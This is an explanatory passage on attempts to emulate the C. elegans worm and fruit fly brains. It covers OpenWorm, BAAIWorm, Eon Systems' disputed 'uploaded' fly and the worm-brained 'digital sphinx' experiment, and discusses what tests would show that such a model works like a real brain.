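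Signals outside the wiring account for part of the gap. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that release neuropeptides and monoamines poorly. The mutants' signals matched the anatomy better, though not well. In 53 pairs of neurons, normal worms had a functional connection and the mutants had none, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside the synapses. The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections. Stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not react. The shortest wired routes to them run through single synapses that anatomists found in only one of four mapped worms. In the mutants, the responses shrank or disappeared.

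The engineered worms crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, against 0.15 for ordinary worms, and their signals may differ too. Responses varied between trials and between animals, sometimes even in sign. Stimulating one neuron at a time also can't show how signals from several neurons combine. Still, the measured signals predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than either the synapse counts or the simulation did.

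### The wiring on its own

Busbice had hoped to show that wiring is enough for simple animals. If it is, the exact weights might not matter much, because the pattern of connections would largely determine the worm's behavior. Some evidence on this comes from reservoir computing, a technique that runs a signal through a fixed network, the "reservoir", and trains only a small readout at the end.

*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used worm connectomes as reservoirs and compared them with randomized networks of the same size. The connectomes covered worms of different ages and three ways of measuring connections. The randomized networks often did better. Results depended heavily on the settings and on how biologists had derived the connectome, while age made no consistent difference.

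The benchmark tests computing tasks, not worm behaviour, so a random network that beats the worm's wiring on it might be useless at crawling. The result is evidence against the worm's wiring being a superior all-purpose design, but it does not show whether the wiring suits a worm's body and needs. The wiring may also have strengths that a score on one task does not measure. Churchland and colleagues tried 96 combinations of settings and found that the worm's network gave relatively steady results, while altered versions that performed better tended to be more sensitive to the settings. They link this trade-off to how they rescaled the weights, so it may not be a property of the wiring alone.

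### What would count as success

Lifelike movement does not show that a simulation works like a worm's brain. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a worm connectome attached to a simulated fly's body, with a trained artificial network translating the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walks very realistically, but Tuthill calls the model "biologically meaningless".

In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, Kaufman proposed a test that such a model would fail. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group to respond in the opposite way, then scan worms from both groups and build a model of each. The models should differ as the living worms did, and should also be able to learn further. The two groups are like the two worms in the worked example, with the same wiring but different weights. Copying only the wiring would therefore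 produce the same model for both groups, as would tuning a general-purpose worm model until it looked right.

Kaufman's test is stricter than Urban's claim requires. It involves reading one animal's memories from a scan, which is harder than working out how worms function in general. Emulating a typical, untrained worm would be a large result and would make Urban's claim true. Such an emulation would still need a strict test. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard criteria, and they want checks on behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interference, as well as on predicted neural activity. That could mean predicting what happens when an experimenter stimulates or destroys a neuron that the modellers had not used in building the model.

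But averaging many worms does not necessarily give a typical worm. Averaging the two worms in the worked example gives both connections a weight of 1.25, which is above the threshold of 1. Both neurons then fire at every touch, and the model gets commands to crawl forward and backward at once. Neither real worm had this conflict. The values have to fit together, so it is safest to take them all from one animal. Data sets that combine structure and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

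Later in Urban's progression, the aim is for Jim to wake up in the computer. That would require passing the harder test, because a model of a typical, untrained human brain would have none of Jim's memories.

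## What worm and fly simulations have achieved

By late 2026 nobody had built a simulated worm that could pass either test. Existing models can crawl, and one can steer towards a target. Neuroscientists have also simulated the brain of a fruit fly, which has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm. In March 2026 a company announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, but that claim was wrong for much the same reasons as Urban's.

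### OpenWorm

On 1 January 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to "simulate the whole C.Elegans brain", and a year later he, Stephen Larson and Matteo Cantarelli started OpenWorm. According to the history on OpenWorm's website, two teams had planned ambitious worm models in the late 1990s but finished neither. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University made a simulated worm back away from a poke on the head. The group didn't know the real connection weights, so it used a machine-learning program to find weights that gave the right reaction.

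Larson hoped researchers would be able to match not only the simulated worm's reactions but also what happens inside it with measurements from real worms, as an emulation requires. The project's 2018 overview article, *OpenWorm*, describes the two main parts of the software. c302 generates models of the nervous system, and Sibernetic simulates the physics of the worm's body in a fluid or a gel. Users of c302 can choose simple threshold neurons or much more detailed cells, whose equations describe the currents through each type of ion channel.

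When Urban's article appeared in January 2015, the project had put out five releases, raised $121,000 on Kickstarter and published papers on connecting model nerve and muscle cells to a simulated body. Progress since then has been slow. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulated worm can crawl, but information passes only from the neurons to the body, so the neurons cannot react to anything the body touches. Finding food by smell, seeking a preferred temperature and learning are still goals. Biologists have electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, and the modellers borrow values for the others from related channels in other species.

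In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, Larson estimated that no model captured even 50 percent of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system. This was a rough judgement, not a measurement. He gave the example of a very simple network that can make a simulated worm crawl forward. The modeller has to retrain the network to make the worm crawl backward, and even then nobody knows whether it backs up as often as a real worm, or for the same reasons.

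At about the same time, Shlizerman and Kim's *Dynamic Worm* (2019) described a model that "emulates the full somatic nervous system", meaning the 279 neurons outside the pharynx that have known connections. The model included muscles and a body, forces on the body affected the neurons, and it could produce typical worm movements. This doesn't really conflict with Larson, who was asking how much of the worm's behaviour a model explains, but anyone who searched the scientific literature for an emulated worm in 2019 could have found one.

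### BAAIWorm

The most detailed worm model to date is probably BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in December 2024. It includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. Zhao's team divided each one into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, used 14 types of ion channel, and put the network in a soft body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm's movements change what it senses, which closes the loop that OpenWorm left open. The worm zigzags towards an attractive target, and *The embodied brain* (2026) notes that real worms do the same in experiments. The current version has no other behaviours.

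The team took the wiring and muscle positions from anatomy and relied heavily on fitting for the rest. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the researchers checked their single-cell models against electrical recordings from five neurons and set the parameters of the others by functional group. They used an optimisation program to find synaptic properties that made the network's activity resemble recordings from living worms, without strictly requiring those properties to match what neurotransmitter data predict.

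The measure of resemblance was the correlation between each pair of neurons, meaning how closely their activity rises and falls together on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical pair was off by about 0.28. This is a respectable fit, but it isn't an independent test, because the program had adjusted the synapses to achieve it. Correlations also don't show which neurons drive others. Two neurons may be active together because one drives the other or because a third drives both.

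Zhao's team found that removing the finished model's synapses, gap junctions or neuron branches disrupted its neural activity and impaired its forward movement. Damage on that scale would probably stop most working networks, including ones that model the worm incorrectly. A harder test would be to remove one neuron and check whether the model develops the same specific defect as a real worm missing that neuron.

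*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of "a specific behavioral regime" rather than a complete digital twin of the worm. That seems right. BAAIWorm also includes only 45 percent of the worm's neurons, half the share that Zanichelli and colleagues require to call a model "whole brain".

### Twenty seconds ahead

In 2024, Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks, without modelling any biology, to predict the worms' brain activity from their earlier activity. The predictions held up for at most about 20 seconds. Each doubling of the data cut the error of one type of network by a factor of about 1.57. From this trend, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. That is a long extrapolation from 284 worms,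 and even if it holds, the networks have no senses and no body to control.

In September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues found that no simulation of the worm accounted for neuropeptides and that every model's predictions were limited to seconds. The data and the necessary expertise were scattered among laboratories. Nobody had recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. The wiring is also less settled than the 1986 map suggests, since as many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age.

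Worm research in 2026 has not changed this picture much. Valverde-Albacete's layered model does include neuropeptides, but it only traces signalling routes and does not simulate a behaving worm. A handful of feedback loops dominate each network in the model. Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026), in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, ran a c302 model with all 302 neurons on a single Intel chip designed to imitate spiking neurons. The chip ran three versions of the model between 514 and 1,211 times faster than the standard software.

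That is a big engineering gain, but Rosen and colleagues compared the chip's output with that of the standard software, not with a worm. They showed that the chip is well suited to running the model. The model uses simple spiking cells, which Larson thought unlikely to be enough, and most of the worm's neurons don't seem to spike.

### The case for trying again

Michael Skuhersky, who is working on a worm simulation, argues in Asterisk that the earlier projects came too soon. In 2013 researchers could not observe activity across a whole worm brain. Since then, microscopes that illuminate tissue with a sheet of light have become fast enough to follow neural activity, and better fluorescent proteins have made that activity easier to see. Skuhersky wants to record thousands of worms, then work out the properties of every neuron and connection using a machine-learning method that searches for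 equations.

The record is discouraging. Scientists have been trying to simulate the worm's brain for more than 25 years, and Skuhersky himself writes that OpenWorm has made no substantial progress in ten years towards a truly scientific simulation of the whole brain. Dalrymple also had a powerful new technique when he started Nemaload, and in 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. But the effort has been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation of any kind.

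A more serious difficulty for Skuhersky's plan is that recordings may not be enough to determine a model's settings. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that many different settings can produce the same activity, and that more data alone does not remove the ambiguity. They propose to predict the settings from images that also show which molecules sit at each synapse. A program would have to learn to do this from examples of tissue that had been both stimulated and imaged in this way, and no standardised collection exists yet. They suggest testing the approach on a whole animal, *C. elegans*.

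Haspel and colleagues also proposed, in 2023, stimulating every neuron systematically, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. Either approach would reduce the ambiguity more than passive recording, so Skuhersky is probably right that the tools are no longer the main obstacle. But no one will know whether the data would be enough to determine a working model until someone tries.

### A fly brain without a worm brain

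In October 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues had it running as a model the same year, using a recipe very close to the one behind Busbice's Lego robot. As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains, they gave every neuron the same threshold and the same electrical properties, and set each connection weight by a simple rule:

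$$w_{ij} = c\,s_{ij}\,n_{ij}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is +1 or −1, depending on the predicted neurotransmitter. The constant $c$ is the same for the whole brain, and the team found it by trial and error. If $c$ is 1 and $s_{ij}$ is −1 only for GABA, this is Busbice's rule.

When Shiu stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired, as they would in a real fly. This is a surprisingly good result for such a crude rule. The rule may suit flies better than worms because it treats neurons as spiking, though predicting which neurons fire is also easier than reproducing everything an animal does. Shiu says the model is extremely simplified, and Skuhersky says it isn't really a simulation because it can't mimic how a whole fly brain functions.

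Urban expected emulation to progress from the worm to the ant and then the mouse. Researchers have instead built a running model of a brain almost nine doublings larger than the worm's nervous system, without having emulated the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues also mention simulations that use heavily simplified neurons and approach the size of a human brain. The number of neurons in a model mostly reflects the available map and computing power, so it is a poor guide to how closely the model works like a brain.

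### The "uploaded" fly

Eon Systems, a San Francisco neurotechnology firm where Shiu is head of engineering, announced an uploaded fly in March 2026. In its video, a simulated fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Human Progress quotes the announcement as describing behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a much more modest account. The team had joined Shiu's brain model to existing models of the fly's visual system and body. The brain and body models exchanged information every 15 milliseconds. Simulated taste or dust stimulated the matching sensory neurons, and the program read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of these controlled turning, another controlled forward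 speed, and others controlled grooming and feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 such neurons.

These signals went to separate controllers that programmers had trained to imitate a walking fly, and the controllers moved the legs. Eon compared its approach to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but the brain model had little to do with how natural the walking looked, because the legs would have moved just as convincingly if a person had set the speed and direction with a joystick.

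Eon also disclosed other limits. The team had chosen by hand how strongly the neurons' activity affected the body. The visual system was "decorative", with no substantial influence on behaviour. Hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing. The company wrote that its results did not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

The details did not satisfy the critics. The Verge quoted a researcher named Bates, who said the claim of a "real uploaded animal" was not credible. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told the site that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's full brain. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, published *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* and called for agreed criteria for success. Shiu largely conceded the point. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions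 about connectome models*, he accepted that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### Flies that play video games

In September 2026 hobbyists started posting videos of simulated fly brains playing games. They used a new map, Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*, which covers the brain and nerve cord of one male fly. Eon's model had lacked the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, reports that the map contains about 166,700 neurons and lists Doom, Minecraft and Bitcoin trading among the demonstrations.

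Most of the simulations whose code Mineault could find did not have a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, had trained on a single track and could not play others because it made little use of what it saw. Other programmers had trained a very flexible controller on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself, and in those cases, Mineault wrote, "the connectome is beside the point". He still enjoyed the videos and thought some real science might come of them.

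Researchers also train controllers of this kind. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues used the complete fly connectome as the fixed structure of a network that controls a simulated body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026) addresses the harder problem of getting behaviour without training.

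### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, Tuthill and their team answered it with the "digital sphinx", the worm-brained fly mentioned earlier. The journal eLife later published the experiment with three reviews. The model works in a loop:

1. The simulated fly body sends sensory information to an artificial network, which passes it to the worm's neurons.
2. The signals spread through a model of the worm's 302 neurons, whose connections stay fixed.
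3. A trained decoder turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles.
4. A physics simulator moves the body, and the loop begins again.

The team trained the artificial parts by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many variations and keeps those that earn a higher reward. In this case, variations earned more reward the more closely they matched the leg movements of real flies. The sphinx learned to walk realistically, even though worms have no legs and their wiring could not contain a plan for using six.

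Lifelike walking is therefore weak evidence that a model works like an animal's brain. Let $W$ stand for lifelike walking and $F$ for the model being faithful to the brain. Seeing $W$ supports $F$ only to the extent that this ratio is greater than 1:

$$\frac{P(W\mid F)}{P(W\mid \text{not }F)}$$

A faithful model would probably walk well, but so would an unfaithful one if somebody has trained a decoder until the body walks. If the two probabilities are 95 and 90 percent, their ratio is about 1.06, so a viewer who put the odds of a faithful model at 1 to 100 before the video should put them at about 1 to 95 afterwards.

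Brunton and Tuthill's team suggested that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, since all the learning happened outside the brain. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, made a similar point about Eon's fly, telling The Transmitter that any random network connected to that body in the same way might make it walk. A simulated fly may not need a connectome, since Janelia Research Campus describes a fly body that walks and flies realistically under trained controllers that follow simple steering commands.

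The reviewers agreed with the warning but found gaps in the experiment. Most obviously, the team never tried the random network. One reviewer also suggested shuffling the worm's connections or replacing its brain with a simple rhythmic system. Until somebody runs such tests, the claim that the worm's wiring contributed nothing is plausible but untested. Nichele's randomised networks don't settle it, since they didn't control any legs.

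Two reviewers doubted that the sphinx was as meaningless as its makers said. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending and flies walk with rhythmic steps, so the decoder may have converted a real rhythm in the worm's circuits into a gait. If so, the method might fail for behaviour without a steady rhythm, such as navigating by sight. That would limit what the sphinx proves, but it wouldn't help Eon much, because walking was the most striking thing its fly did.

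One of these reviewers also asked how the team could have discovered that the model was bad if they hadn't known it from the start. The walking would have looked just as good if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly. They could have tested the model by swapping in a random network or by checking predictions that nobody had trained it to make. Shiu's original brain model does better on the second test than the fly in Eon's video. Its makers could adjust only one constant, so they could not have made it fit whatever they liked, and other researchers have since used it to predict neural activity in taste, grooming and locomotion.
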